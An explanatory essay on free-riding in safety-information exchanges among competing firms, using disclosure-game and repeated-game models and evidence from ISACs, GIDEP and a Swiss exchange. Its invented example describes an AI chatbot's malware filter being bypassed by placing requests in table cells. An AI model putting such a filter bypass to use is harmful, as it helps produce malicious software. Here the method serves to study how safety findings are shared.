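# Hidden Free-Riding in Safety Exchanges: Trivial, Sanitized and Late Contributions

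## How competitors share safety findings, and what counts as holding back

In a safety exchange, organizations, often competitors, share safety or security findings with one another. A finding is a fact about a failure, threat or weakness that other members could use to prevent harm, such as the internet address an attacker is using or a fault in software that several firms run. Each report a member submits is a contribution. Telephone companies and technology firms have run such exchanges for about 25 years. More recently, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, signed an agreement to share safety information.

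Attackers reuse their methods and rival products often have the same faults, so what one firm learns from an incident can help others avoid a similar one. But nobody outside a firm can see what it has learned. This allows hidden free-riding, in which a member benefits from what others share and appears to contribute by attending meetings and filing reports, but withholds the findings that would be valuable to its rivals.

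### Where the sharing centers came from

Much of the experience with such exchanges comes from information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), through which firms in one sector exchange security information. They began with *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), President Bill Clinton's order on protecting banks, power supplies, telephone networks and other critical infrastructure. Because Clinton preferred voluntary participation to regulation, he instructed officials to "strongly encourage" companies to create a center and left its design to the companies.

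The center would gather companies' reports, analyze them, sanitize them "appropriately" and pass the results to industry and to a new warning center at the FBI. Clinton suggested modeling it on the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. It would then have technical experts but no power to regulate or prosecute, which presumably made it safer for companies to report failures. Clinton also commissioned studies of the liability companies might incur by sharing, other legal obstacles, and ways to protect trade secrets, so the main reasons for holding back were known before the first center opened.

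The telecommunications industry had its ISAC by early 2000, according to NSTAC, a committee that advises the US president on telecommunications security. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reports that 19 leading technology companies announced an ISAC for their own industry in January 2001. A month later, the Congressional Research Service (2001), which briefs the US Congress, still listed as unsettled whether companies were able and willing to share information with the government.

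### From discovery to use

Many people handle a safety finding before it protects anyone. Someone at the firm has to notice the failure and work out its cause. Lawyers and executives review a draft report, staff remove what the firm cannot or will not disclose, and the firm submits the rest. The exchange distributes the report, and then an engineer at another firm has to read it, decide whether it applies, and change something.

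Findings can lose value at each of these steps. Some never enter the process because firms overlook them. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US standards agency NIST, advises firms to look for threat information that they already store but do not regularly review. At the review stage, lawyers and executives may limit what kinds of information the firm shares and in how much technical detail. The handbook considers this appropriate when the concern is legitimate, but warns that arbitrary limits make reports less useful and delay them.

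Redaction can also accidentally make data less useful. When a firm disguises the internet addresses in a traffic log, it has to disguise each address the same way throughout, or recipients can no longer trace which machine contacted which. Firms may share more if they can report anonymously, but recipients then have less confidence in the reports and cannot tell whether two matching reports come from independent sources or from the same one.

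Handling rules can keep a report from the people who need it. Under the strictest marking of the Traffic Light Protocol, a color code for how far recipients may pass information on, a person who hears something in a meeting may not repeat it even to colleagues, so the engineer who could fix the fault may never hear of it. Other reports reach the right people and still go unused. Wagner, Mahbub and colleagues (2019) describe recipients who struggle to understand shared threat information and make it relevant to their own organization. An exchange that judges a contribution by what recipients did with it has to allow for both problems, since the sender may have done everything right.

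### A shared good that only its holder can see

People free-ride when they enjoy a shared good without helping to provide it. Safety findings are easy to free-ride on because ten firms can use one as easily as a single firm can, and members usually receive what others send even if they have sent nothing themselves. Suppose a report costs its sender $30,000 in staff time and saves each of nine other members $10,000. The group gains $60,000, but the sender loses $30,000, and if the members compete, the savings go to its rivals. The sender comes out ahead only if the others share useful findings in return.

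Staff time may be the smallest drawback of sharing. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* notes that firms also fear breaking privacy or antitrust law and worry that news of an attack will hurt sales or the share price. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, an economic analysis, finds that sharing lets each firm reach a given level of security for less money, but that without some added incentive each firm will renege and rely on the others' security spending. Later models, including the one in Naghizadeh and Liu's *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (2016), let members reward or punish one another over repeated rounds.

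Holding back is harder to police when members contribute findings instead of cash. If members paid dues, a treasurer could see who had not paid, and every member's $1,000 would be worth the same. But only the firm that made a discovery knows there is anything to share. It also knows far more than anyone else about what the discovery is worth, though it may have to guess whether its rivals' systems have the same fault.

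Recipients learn a contribution's value late, if at all. In *Share and benefit*, Reittinger, Grill and Pernul (2026) interviewed 15 security professionals about sharing and then built a trial marketplace for threat reports. They encountered this problem because a buyer has to pay for a report before finding out whether it is any good.

### Four ways of giving little

Lurking means receiving what others share while contributing nothing or almost nothing. A member that doesn't want to be known as a lurker has to send something, but its contributions can still be weak in several ways.

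A trivial contribution is a report that counts as participation but gives recipients little new or useful information. An example would be a list of malicious addresses that every member already gets from a public feed.

A sanitized contribution is a report from which the sender has removed details that recipients need. The definition depends on recipients' needs because some sanitizing is routine, and the founders of the ISACs expected it. Recipients normally don't need customers' names, but they can't check their own safeguards if the sender removes the conditions under which a safeguard fails.

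A late contribution is a report that a member sends after most of its value to recipients has gone. Whether a report is late depends on how quickly the finding loses value as well as on the reporting lag, which is the time between a member's discovery of a finding and its submission to the exchange. For example, a two-day lag makes a report late if an attack spreads in hours, while a two-month lag may do little harm if the fault is obscure and nobody else is close to finding it.

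A simple identity ties these definitions together:

**value to a recipient = relevance × new information × usable detail × share of value remaining at arrival**

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Relevance is how far the finding applies to systems the recipient runs or threats it faces. New information is the share of the report that the recipient did not already know on the day the sender made the discovery. Usable detail is how much the report contains of what the recipient needs in order to act. The last factor is the share of the possible benefit that the recipient can still obtain when the report arrives. Measuring new information as of the day of discovery avoids double counting, because anything the recipient learns elsewhere during a delay lowers only the last factor.

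The score multiplies the factors because a report that fails on any one of them is useless, however well it does on the others. If an exchange averaged them instead, a prompt, relevant and entirely new report with no usable detail would score 0.75 despite being useless.

Johnson and colleagues make many of the same points in their advice on threat indicators, which are technical signs of an attack, such as a malicious internet address or the fingerprint of a harmful file. They say a good indicator is timely, relevant, accurate, specific and actionable. Novelty is not on their list, but an exchange needs it, because even a perfect report is no help if everyone already knows what it says. The identity has no separate factor for accuracy, and false details count as unusable. This is a simplification, because the identity cannot go below zero, while a wrong report can do harm by giving recipients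 a false sense of security or sending their staff after a fault that does not exist.

### One invented finding, reported five ways

On 1 March, Arbor, an imaginary AI developer, discovers that the filter that stops its chatbot from helping to write malicious software fails whenever the user puts the request into the cells of a table. Its rivals Birch and Cedar trained their filters in much the same way and unknowingly have the same fault. At the start of May, a hobbyist will post the trick online, and both companies will fix the fault within days.

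A full report would describe the type of input, include examples that get past the safeguards, and explain the retraining that fixed the vulnerability. The scores below are illustrative judgments.

| What Arbor does | Relevance | New information | Usable detail | Share remaining | Value to Birch | Reports counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the full report on 4 March | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
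| Trivial: reports a familiar weakness instead | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 1 |
| Sanitized: sends one vague sentence on 4 March | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Late: sends the full report on 10 May | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Lurking: sends nothing | – | – | – | – | 0 | 0 |

In the trivial case, Arbor reports promptly and at length that very long conversations can wear a safeguard down. Birch has known this for a year, and Arbor still keeps the table trick to itself. The sanitized report mentions the real discovery, but only as an issue with certain structured inputs that Arbor has now resolved. This is accurate but too vague for Birch to build a test from. The late report is complete, but it arrives after Birch has made its own repair, so Birch can learn only whether Arbor's fix was better. Because Arbor files a report in all three cases, counting reports would identify only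 the lurker, which files none.

A report's relevance can also fall to zero for some recipients. If Arbor reports a fault in speech recognition, the report is worth nothing to Birch, which makes no speech products, however much it helps Cedar. A report therefore has a separate value for each recipient, and its worth to the exchange is the total of those values.

Arbor's holding back would be harder to notice if it lowered all three factors moderately instead of pushing any one of them so close to zero. It could send a report half of which Birch already knows, leave out half of the detail, and wait until half of the value has gone. Birch would then receive an eighth of the value it could have had (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

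### Weak reports with innocent causes

Suppose instead that Arbor sends the same vague sentence because it does not yet understand why the filter failed. Birch is no better off, but Arbor has not withheld anything. A member withholds a finding when it has the finding, could send it in a useful form, and chooses not to. By that definition, many members that stay silent or send thin reports are not withholding anything.

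Some members have found little or nothing to share. One participant told Reittinger and colleagues of getting only "high-level insights in 90% of incidents", and the researchers found this typical of small organizations, which run fewer security systems. Larger firms could document root causes and preventive measures but rarely produced threat reports that detailed. A report with little detail is therefore more suspicious when it comes from a large firm than from a small one.

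It is even harder to tell whether members that post nothing are holding back. In *Efficient collective action for tackling time-critical cybersecurity threats*, Gillard, Percia David and colleagues (2023) studied a sharing platform run by Luxembourg's computer incident response center. Of its 1,908 member organizations, 1,423, or about 75%, had posted nothing to the whole community. Some of them may only read, while others may share within private subgroups, which the researchers could not observe.

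Other members have findings to send but too few people to prepare them. Of the 15 professionals Reittinger and colleagues interviewed, four named lack of time as an obstacle to sharing, while 14 named distrust of the recipients and 13 doubted that sharing would benefit them. The sample is small, mostly European and not random, but it suggests that members who deliberately withhold findings often do so because they fear a leak or doubt the benefit, rather than because they plan to exploit the others. A member that withholds its findings out of fear, sends something harmless and keeps reading everyone else's is still free-riding, but better confidentiality might lead it to share more.

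The law can also stop a willing member from sharing. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share threat information with each other, and *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) lists an antitrust exemption among its provisions. That protection lapsed for six weeks in the fall of 2025 and again at the end of January 2026, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), and Congress restored it in early February. It is now due to expire on 11 December 2026, as Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*. An American firm that stopped sharing in October 2025 may just have been following its lawyers' advice.

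Legal worries can be mistaken, or can serve as an excuse for not sharing. Two of Reittinger and colleagues' participants cited the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, although it allows firms to share threat information if they keep personal data to a minimum.

Unfinished analysis is the hardest of these causes to tell from stalling. A firm that reports too early may mislead everyone, and a firm watching an attacker may need to avoid alerting them. Johnson and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to share the report early, marked as "currently under investigation" and with instructions not to pass it on or probe the suspect sites. Contributors to the Luxembourg platform had marked only about 57% of its 39,639 entries as complete, and Gillard and colleagues could not tell whether the rest were difficult to analyse or people had forgotten to close them.

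An exchange sees a report, its date and perhaps what recipients thought of it, but hardly ever the firm's internal discussion about what to send. It can therefore measure the value of contributions with some confidence, but has to infer motive cautiously, relying more on a long run of reports than on any single one. A member that is short of staff needs an easier way to report. If the exchange mistakes it for a free-rider and punishes it, the member will probably leave or learn to pad its count with trivial reports.

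## Why silence and weak reports are hard to punish

Members of an exchange rarely have access to a firm's internal information, so they can only guess what it has left out and treat it better or worse accordingly. Economists have studied such guesses since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where companies know more about their own prospects than investors do. Under some conditions, suspicion alone is enough to make a firm report everything, but safety exchanges rarely meet those conditions.

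### When silence gives a member away

In 1981 Grossman and Milgrom each argued that a firm gains nothing by keeping quiet if everyone knows it holds a piece of information and it can prove whatever it reports. Economists call this argument unraveling.

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the example of students who choose whether to reveal their grade averages, which are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal theirs, people will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of the rest. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by revealing their average. Once they do, people will assume that a silent student has about 2.45, so students between 2.45 and 2.9 will reveal theirs too, and so on down to the bottom of the scale.

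The same logic would apply to Arbor, the imaginary AI developer, if its rivals knew that it had found something out about its filter in March. If Arbor stayed silent, they would assume something worse than what it had found, so it would report even an embarrassing finding and the exchange would need no penalties.

Unraveling stops early if reporting is a burden. Suppose each finding has a rating from 0 to 1 for how well it reflects on the firm that holds it, with every rating equally likely. A 0 might be gross negligence and a 1 a clever catch. Let k be the burden of reporting on the same scale, and suppose firms stay silent about findings rated below t. Others will rate a silent firm at t/2, the average of what silent firms are hiding. A firm with a finding rated t gets t − k by reporting and t/2 by staying silent. The cutoff is where these are equal, at t = 2k. A burden of 0.1 therefore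 keeps the worst fifth of findings hidden, and at 0.5 or above nobody reports.

Sharing a report can mean work to verify it or the loss of a business secret. Smith notes that a firm tends to keep good news to itself when the news would also help its competitors. The findings most worth sharing in a safety exchange would help them, since these findings apply to competitors' systems too.

### When nobody knows whether there is a finding

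Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news even when releasing it would not hurt the firm's earnings. One of his answers is that investors may not know whether the manager has any news. Members of a safety exchange are in the same position, because findings turn up at unpredictable times and a firm that has found nothing cannot prove it. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), the common theme of several models in which unraveling fails is that others are unsure how much evidence the sender has, and the sender cannot prove that it has no more.

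Dye's model is simple enough to solve by hand. Let p be the probability that a member has a finding, and keep the 0-to-1 ratings. Reporting is now no burden. A member can only report truthfully or stay silent, and it wants the others to think as well of it as possible.

Suppose members stay silent about findings rated below a threshold t. A share 1 − p of all members are silent because they have found nothing, and the best guess about them is the overall average of 1/2. Another share, p·t, are silent because they are hiding a finding somewhere between 0 and t, for which the average is t/2. The best guess about any silent member is the weighted average of the two:

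**[(1−p)·1/2 + p·t·t/2] / [(1−p) + p·t]**

A member whose finding is exactly at the threshold does equally well by reporting and by staying silent, so this expression must equal t. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives:

**p·t²/2 + (1−p)·t − (1−p)/2 = 0**

The positive solution is t = s/(1+s), where s is the square root of 1 − p. The share of members who stay silent is also s, so a fraction 1 − s of the silent members are hiding something.

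| Chance that a member has a finding (p) | Threshold below which it stays silent (t) | Share of silent members who are hiding a finding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

When findings are rare, members hide almost half of them, because a silent member is easily mistaken for one that has found nothing. They never hide more than half, since a member with a better-than-average finding always gains by reporting it.

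The last column shows why silence is hard to punish. If half of all members have a finding, 71% of the silent ones have nothing to report, so a penalty for silence would fall mostly on them. Even when nine in ten members have a finding, almost a third of the silent ones would be penalized wrongly.

Evidence that a finding exists makes withholding it less attractive, because rivals are less likely to believe that a silent participant has nothing to report. Suppose Arbor is hiding a finding rated 0.3, and its rivals think there is a 50% chance that it has a finding at all. They then notice that Arbor has rebuilt its filter overnight, and raise that estimate to 90%. Arbor's rating for staying silent falls from 0.41 to 0.24, so it now does better to report. The evidence doesn't have to reveal what Arbor found, only that it found something. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*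 presents a related model in which investors sometimes find out whether a firm has received information. The more likely they are to find out, the less the firm withholds.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) challenges Dye's pessimism. It finds that full disclosure can survive even when some firms have nothing to disclose, provided that everyone assumes the worst about any firm that stays silent. The uninformed firms then end up with nothing. An exchange could in principle treat every silent member as if it were hiding a disaster, but firms that had found nothing would have little reason to stay.

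All of this assumes that a member knows what will impress the others. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives uncertainty about the audience's preferences as another reason to stay quiet. For example, Arbor may not know whether its rivals will see a report about a broken filter as a sign of diligence or carelessness.

Dye's threshold also means that members decide whether to share a finding by how it reflects on them, which has little to do with how useful it is to others. They may report every problem they cleverly caught but withhold the embarrassing lapses that other members are about to repeat.

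### Reporting the good news only

A member with several facts to report can share only some of them instead of staying silent. Shin's *News Management and the Value of Firms* (1994) models managers who do not lie but choose which news to release. Shin developed the idea in *Disclosures and Asset Returns* (2003) and restated the 2003 model in *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (2006). In that model, a firm runs several projects, each of which succeeds with probability r. By the time of the report, the manager has learned each project's outcome with probability θ. Managers can show investors any outcome they have learned but cannot invent one.

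Complete honesty cannot last in this setting. If investors believed that reports were complete, they would treat every missing project as undecided, and the manager could raise the share price by leaving out the failures. What can last is the "sanitization strategy", in which the manager reports every success and no failures. Investors expect this and mark down whatever the report leaves out. They put the chance that an unmentioned project succeeds at:

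**(r − θr) / (1 − θr)**

Suppose Arbor tests ten safeguards, each with an 80% chance of holding up, and reports only on those that did. Rivals who think Arbor has seen half of the results will give each unmentioned safeguard a 67% chance of holding up, while rivals who think it has seen 90% will give each a 29% chance. As in Dye's model, rivals grow more suspicious as the chance rises that the sender knows more than it reports. Shin calls the strategy of reporting only successes a caricature and notes that more complicated equilibria exist, but it captures how managers use their discretion to present the best case.

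A vague report works in much the same way. *Module 4* (Jiang, 2025), a lecture on Shin's 1994 model, considers a manager who knows only that the firm's value lies within some range. The manager may report a wider range, as long as it contains the true value. Similarly, Arbor might describe a safeguard as "at least level three" when six levels of strength are possible and equally likely. A trusting reader would see a 25% chance that the safeguard is exactly level three. A reader who knows that Arbor reports good news and drops bad news would expect it to have probably mentioned level four if it could. If Arbor had an even chance of learning about each higher level, this second reader would put the chance of exactly level three at 53%.

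Investors can tolerate sanitized reports because they only need a fair price, which they can get by discounting what they read. Engineers at Birch, another developer in the exchange, need the missing details to protect a chatbot. They may correctly conclude that Arbor is hiding a failure and still not know that the failure involves table cells.

The exchange also has trouble proving that anything is missing. If Arbor reports on six safeguards out of ten, the exchange can't tell whether Arbor sanitized the report or shared everything it had, unless it knows that Arbor saw all ten results.

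### Can the threat of expulsion keep members honest?

According to Smith, managers release bad news more often than models of a single disclosure decision can explain. He suggests that some want a reputation for being forthcoming and others fear lawsuits. Members of an exchange also have a reputation to lose because they deal with each other repeatedly, and the group can expel a member it catches withholding information.

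Suppose that in each period membership is worth b to a firm and honest sharing costs it c. The firm values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. An honest member earns b − c every period, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) in total.

A member that withholds saves c today. With probability q the exchange catches it and expels it, and it then loses all its future payoffs, which are worth δ(b−c)/(1−δ) today. Honesty pays if the expected loss is at least as large as the saving:

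**q·δ(b−c)/(1−δ) ≥ c**

Rearranging gives the detection rate that the exchange needs:

**q ≥ (1−δ)c / [δ(b−c)]**

With b = 10 and δ = 0.9, the exchange needs to catch only about 7% of withholding if sharing costs 4. It needs to catch 44% if sharing costs 8, and every case if sharing costs 9. Above 9, even catching every case is not enough to deter withholding. The required rate rises steeply because a higher cost increases the temptation to withhold and also makes membership less valuable.

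More patient members are easier to keep honest. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the required detection rate at a cost of 9 falls from 100% to about 9%. But δ also reflects the chance that the exchange will still exist, so a firm that expects it to collapse next year has little to lose by cheating now.

The formula assumes that sharing costs the same in every period, but real findings vary. Suppose honest sharing costs 4 on average, so that a member's future payoffs are worth 54 today. A rare finding that would cost 30 to share is still worth reporting if the chance of getting caught withholding it is at least 30/54, or 56%. Members will therefore share an occasional finding that costs them more than a whole period's benefit. As with constant costs, the more a finding costs to share, the better the exchange must be at detecting when it is withheld.

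The findings that are most damaging for a firm to share are therefore the hardest to obtain. They may also be harder to detect than routine ones, because a firm that fears a lawsuit or losing its technical lead will tell fewer employees about them.

### False alarms and empty threats

The calculation so far assumes that the exchange never expels an honest member. But a firm might overlook a fault that outsiders later notice, and look as if it had concealed it. Let e be the chance that the exchange wrongly expels an honest member in any period. The condition becomes:

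**q ≥ e + [1 − δ(1−e)]c / [δ(b−c)]**

| Cost of honest sharing (c) | Detection needed with no false alarms | Detection needed with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 9% |
| 4 | 7% | 16% |
| 6 | 17% | 29% |
| 8 | 44% | 69% |
| 9 | 100% | impossible |

A false-alarm rate of 5% roughly doubles the detection needed to deter cheating when the cost is 4. It also shortens an honest firm's expected membership to 20 periods, which reduces the value of joining from 60 to about 41. Members have less to lose from cheating if the exchange may expel them even when they are honest.

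Expelling every member that reports nothing would be far worse. This rule would catch every firm that hid a finding by staying silent, but if half of all members have a finding each period, it would also expel half of the honest firms each time. At a cost of 4, honest membership would be worth only about 11. On the Luxembourg platform that Gillard and colleagues studied, the rule would have expelled three-quarters of the members, including any that shared only in private groups.

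In Naghizadeh and Liu's repeated game, a monitor such as a government body or research group announces each round whether it thinks each firm is sharing fully. It catches a concealing firm with probability α, above one half, and wrongly accuses an honest firm with probability ε, below one half. Naghizadeh and Liu prove that sufficiently patient firms can sustain almost full sharing even with such a monitor.

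Their result requires the group to sometimes punish firms even when everyone has been honest. In their two-firm example, if the monitor suspects only one firm, that firm's future payoffs fall and the other's rise. When the two firms' payoffs count equally, the required shift is the cost of sharing divided by α − ε, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A monitor with 90% detection and 10% false alarms requires a shift of 1.25 times the cost, while one with 60% detection and 40% false alarms requires five times the cost. A poor monitor can still support cooperation in theory, but only through large penalties that often fall on honest firms.

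An exchange without a monitor could ask members to report their suspicions of one another. To prevent false accusations, Naghizadeh and Liu set the penalties so that a firm's own payoff never depends on what it says about others. This removes any reason to lie, but gives firms no strong reason to tell the truth. They also assume that monitoring is free and leave open how patient firms must be for a given level of accuracy. They show that cooperation is possible in principle, but not that any actual exchange is accurate enough to achieve it.

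The threat of expulsion also has to be believable. The most active organization on the Luxembourg platform had contributed 19% of all entries. Some of those entries may have had little value, but the other members would hesitate to expel such a contributor, and it would know that. A threat to move benefits from a suspected member to the others, as in Naghizadeh and Liu's example, is more believable because the others gain from carrying it out. An exchange might do this by delaying the suspect's access to new reports or charging it a higher fee.

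Expulsion hurts less if the findings reach former members anyway, for example through a shared supplier or a public warning. Suppose an expelled firm still gets 3 of the original 10 units of benefit. The required detection rate then rises from 7% to 15%, assuming a sharing cost of 4 and no false alarms.

Heavier penalties may help less than expected. Dye (2013), in *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose*, modeled firms that must by law disclose important information to investors and pay damages if caught withholding it. He found that higher damages or better detection can sometimes lead firms to withhold more, because investors' hopes of compensation affect the price they will pay for a silent firm's shares. This result probably does not carry over to an exchange that punishes members by expelling them, since expulsion compensates no one. But members with a duty to report would still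 weigh the cost of complying against the risk of getting caught, as the firms in Dye's model do.

### Where the costs and benefits come from

The repeated game takes the benefit b and the cost c as given. Two earlier models of security sharing offer explanations for both, but they give different predictions of how a firm responds when its partner shares more.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn deliberately left rivalry out of their model in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003). No firm profits from another's breach, and sharing has no direct cost. The firms still end up sharing nothing, because a firm that receives more help spends less on its own security and so has less to offer in return.

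Their equations yield a simple example. Suppose two firms would each spend $10 million on security if they worked alone, and a dollar of one firm's spending, if fully shared, protects the other as much as a dollar of its own. If each shares half of what it learns, each can spend $6.7 million and be as safe as before. Suppose the first firm then stops sharing. The second must again spend $10 million, half of which still benefits the first, so the first needs to spend only $5 million. The second firm spends $10 million whether it shares or not, so it has no reason to keep sharing.

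As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the actual losses of the others, minus the losses expected if everyone shared fully. Each firm would then care about its partners' breaches as much as its own, and the charges would average zero if all behaved well. But the exchange would have to verify every member's losses and know how spending affects the risk of a breach. A firm that hides its findings could presumably hide its losses too. They concede that the evidence on actual sharing was thin, citing a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said they notified an ISAC after a security incident, while about 48% told nobody.

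Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by modeling how customers respond to sharing. In their model, customers trust a firm more when they know its competitor shares security information with it, so sharing can increase demand for both firms' products. One firm's sharing then encourages the other to share more and to invest more in security. The effect is stronger when the products are close substitutes, because sharing also softens price competition. This contradicts the common expectation that close rivals have the least reason to cooperate.

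In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share some of their information but never all of it, because reports may leak and drive customers away. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because it depends on the assumptions that the damage from leaks outweighs the gain in demand when firms share everything, and that the gain outweighs the damage when they share nothing. In the same model, firms share nothing if sharing reduces demand instead of increasing it.

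In a confidential exchange, customers can see that a firm is a member but cannot read its reports. If membership alone reassures them, the firm can get much of the increase in demand while sharing very little with its rivals.

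## Members who receive but rarely contribute

Lurking takes no deception, and in many exchanges nobody keeps track of who has gone quiet.

Open feeds make lurking easiest. A service such as the US government's Automated Indicator Sharing program sends threat indicators straight to a member's computers, so a firm can benefit for years without writing a report. Other exchanges ask members to contribute when they join but do little to follow up. For example, the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) lets US and Canadian government agencies and their suppliers warn each other about defective parts, and members agree to supply information as well as use it. Olness (2024), in *Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP)*, put its membership at over 5,000 organizations. The program was still developing a tool to monitor when memberships expire.

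In an exchange of 5,000 organizations, nobody will notice if one never contributes, although people would notice a silent member in a group of ten. Each organization can also reason that its own report would make little difference.

In an early measurement of this pattern, Adar and Huberman (2000) spent 24 hours monitoring Gnutella, a file-sharing network that kept no record of who shared what. *Free riding on Gnutella* reports that 66% of 33,335 computers offered no files, while the top 1% offered 37% of all files. About 63% of the computers that did offer files never answered a search, so many of them had nothing that anyone wanted. But Adar and Huberman could not see how much each user downloaded, so some of those who gave nothing may also have taken little.

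### Measuring who contributes

The operator of an exchange can usually see which reports each member sends and opens, and three simple measures provide most of the information it needs. The participation rate is the share of members that sent at least one report in a given period. Concentration is the share of all reports that came from the top one or two contributors. The read-to-sent ratio is the number of reports a member opened divided by the number it sent.

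Suppose Arbor, Birch and Cedar belong to an exchange with seven other developers, and the ten members send 40 reports in a year.

| Member | Reports sent | Reports read | Read per report sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbor | 20 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Birch | 10 | 24 | 2.4 |
| Cedar | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| Dogwood | 3 | 36 | 12 |
| Elm | 2 | 30 | 15 |
| Fir | 0 | 40 | – |
| Ginkgo | 0 | 36 | – |
| Hazel | 0 | 14 | – |
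| Ivy | 0 | 0 | – |
| Juniper | 0 | 0 | – |

Five of the ten members sent something, so the participation rate is 50%. The rate depends heavily on the period measured, because a member that reports once a year sends nothing in the other three quarters. If only Arbor, Birch and Cedar report in the spring, the rate for that quarter is 30%.

Arbor sent half of the reports and Birch sent a quarter, so the exchange would lose half its supply if Arbor left. This concentration doesn't prove that the others are shirking, because Arbor may be much larger and find more faults.

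Members opened reports 220 times, or 5.5 times for each report sent. This ratio is undefined for members that sent nothing, so the operator has to look only at how much they read. Fir read every report, so it is a full lurker. Ivy and Juniper read none, so they are absent members and get no benefit. Excluding them raises the participation rate to five out of eight, or 63%.

Reading is also hard to count, because one download may serve a hundred engineers, or nobody may act on it. None of the three measures accounts for quality.

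### Why members of a Swiss exchange share

MELANI, Switzerland's national ISAC, had a closed group of 424 security managers from banks, energy companies, government bodies and other operators of critical infrastructure. Sharing was voluntary. *To share or not to share* (Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues, 2019) reports an anonymous survey of the group from late 2017. The survey received 262 responses, 188 of them complete enough for the main analysis.

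Managers reported their sharing in two ways. For frequency, they rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that they often shared their knowledge, experience and documents. For intensity, they estimated how often they commented on what others had shared, on a seven-step scale from "never" to "every time". Frequency averaged 2.68, slightly below the neutral midpoint. Intensity averaged 2.34, between "rarely" (less than 10% of opportunities) and "occasionally" (about 30%).

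Mermoud and colleagues predicted that managers would share more if they thought sharing was worthwhile, expected something in return, hoped to improve their reputation, or trusted that other members' information was useful. They predicted that managers would share less if they found it laborious. They also divided reciprocity into help from other members and material rewards such as a bonus or job security.

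| What the manager believes | Sharing own knowledge | Commenting on others' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing is worthwhile | No clear link | More |
| Other members will help in return | More | More |
| Sharing will bring pay or job security | More | No clear link |
| Sharing takes a lot of time and effort | Less | Less |
| Sharing will improve my reputation | No clear link | No clear link |
| Other members' information is useful | More | No clear link |

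Only effort and the expectation of help were clearly linked to both kinds of sharing. Effort was linked most strongly to commenting, which suggests that busy managers stop replying first. Material rewards mattered less to managers who trusted the information they received, but the expectation of help mattered about equally with or without that trust.

Two of these beliefs are narrower than they sound. Mermoud, Keupp and colleagues' earlier *Incentives for Human Agents to Share Security Information* reports the first result in the table as an effect of the value managers expect from the information they receive. But the published survey items are about whether sharing helps protect an organization, which is closer to a general attitude. Trust here means confidence that colleagues' knowledge is sound. The researchers dropped an item on whether colleagues would take advantage of what they learned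 because it fitted poorly with the others. The survey therefore cannot test the distrust of recipients that Reittinger and colleagues' interviewees described.

The survey was taken at a single point in time and relies on self-reports. Managers who rarely share may cite the effort afterwards to justify it, and the 162 members who did not respond may include many of those who contribute least. Still, the results give an exchange more reason to make reporting quicker than to offer praise or badges.

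### Counterfeit parts and five busy companies

GIDEP's report counts provide evidence that does not depend on how members describe themselves. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016), a review by the US Congress's audit office, counted 526 reports of suspected counterfeits in the five years to September 2015. Three distributors filed 103 of them and two equipment manufacturers filed 122, so five companies accounted for 43% of the total. Government agencies filed only 43, and the Army, the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency filed none.

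Reports fell from 261 in fiscal year 2011 to 43 in 2015, even though the Defense Department made reporting mandatory for its agencies in 2013 and for many contractors in 2014. Officials gave GAO an innocent explanation, that buyers had become more careful about their suppliers and encountered fewer counterfeits. The early figures were also unusually high. Attention from Congress had prompted contractors to search their stock, and an amnesty in late 2010 let members report a part without naming the seller. The amnesty mostly brought in distributors that have reported little since.

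ERAI (2013), which runs a private database of suspect parts, doubted that the threat had declined, since reports to other databases, including its own, did not suggest a decline. It also noted that a single contractor had filed nearly half of the GIDEP reports published since a Senate hearing on counterfeits.

Members gave GAO several reasons for not reporting:

- Some contractors feared damaging their relationship with a supplier, or a lawsuit if the part proved genuine. They disagreed about whether a 2012 law protected them well enough.
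- The Army and Air Force relied on their contractors to report.
- Many smaller suppliers fell outside the reporting rule.
- Some officials wanted to wait for the end of a criminal investigation.
- One official knew that the rules required him to report any suspect part, but thought GIDEP should contain only confirmed counterfeits.

Few of these cases are attempts to exploit other members. Fear of exposure seems to matter most. ERAI, which keeps its sources anonymous, received over 4,000 reports in roughly the same period, more than seven times GIDEP's total, and officials attributed this largely to the anonymity. The comparison is rough, since ERAI also covers the commercial electronics trade and GAO did not check ERAI's data.

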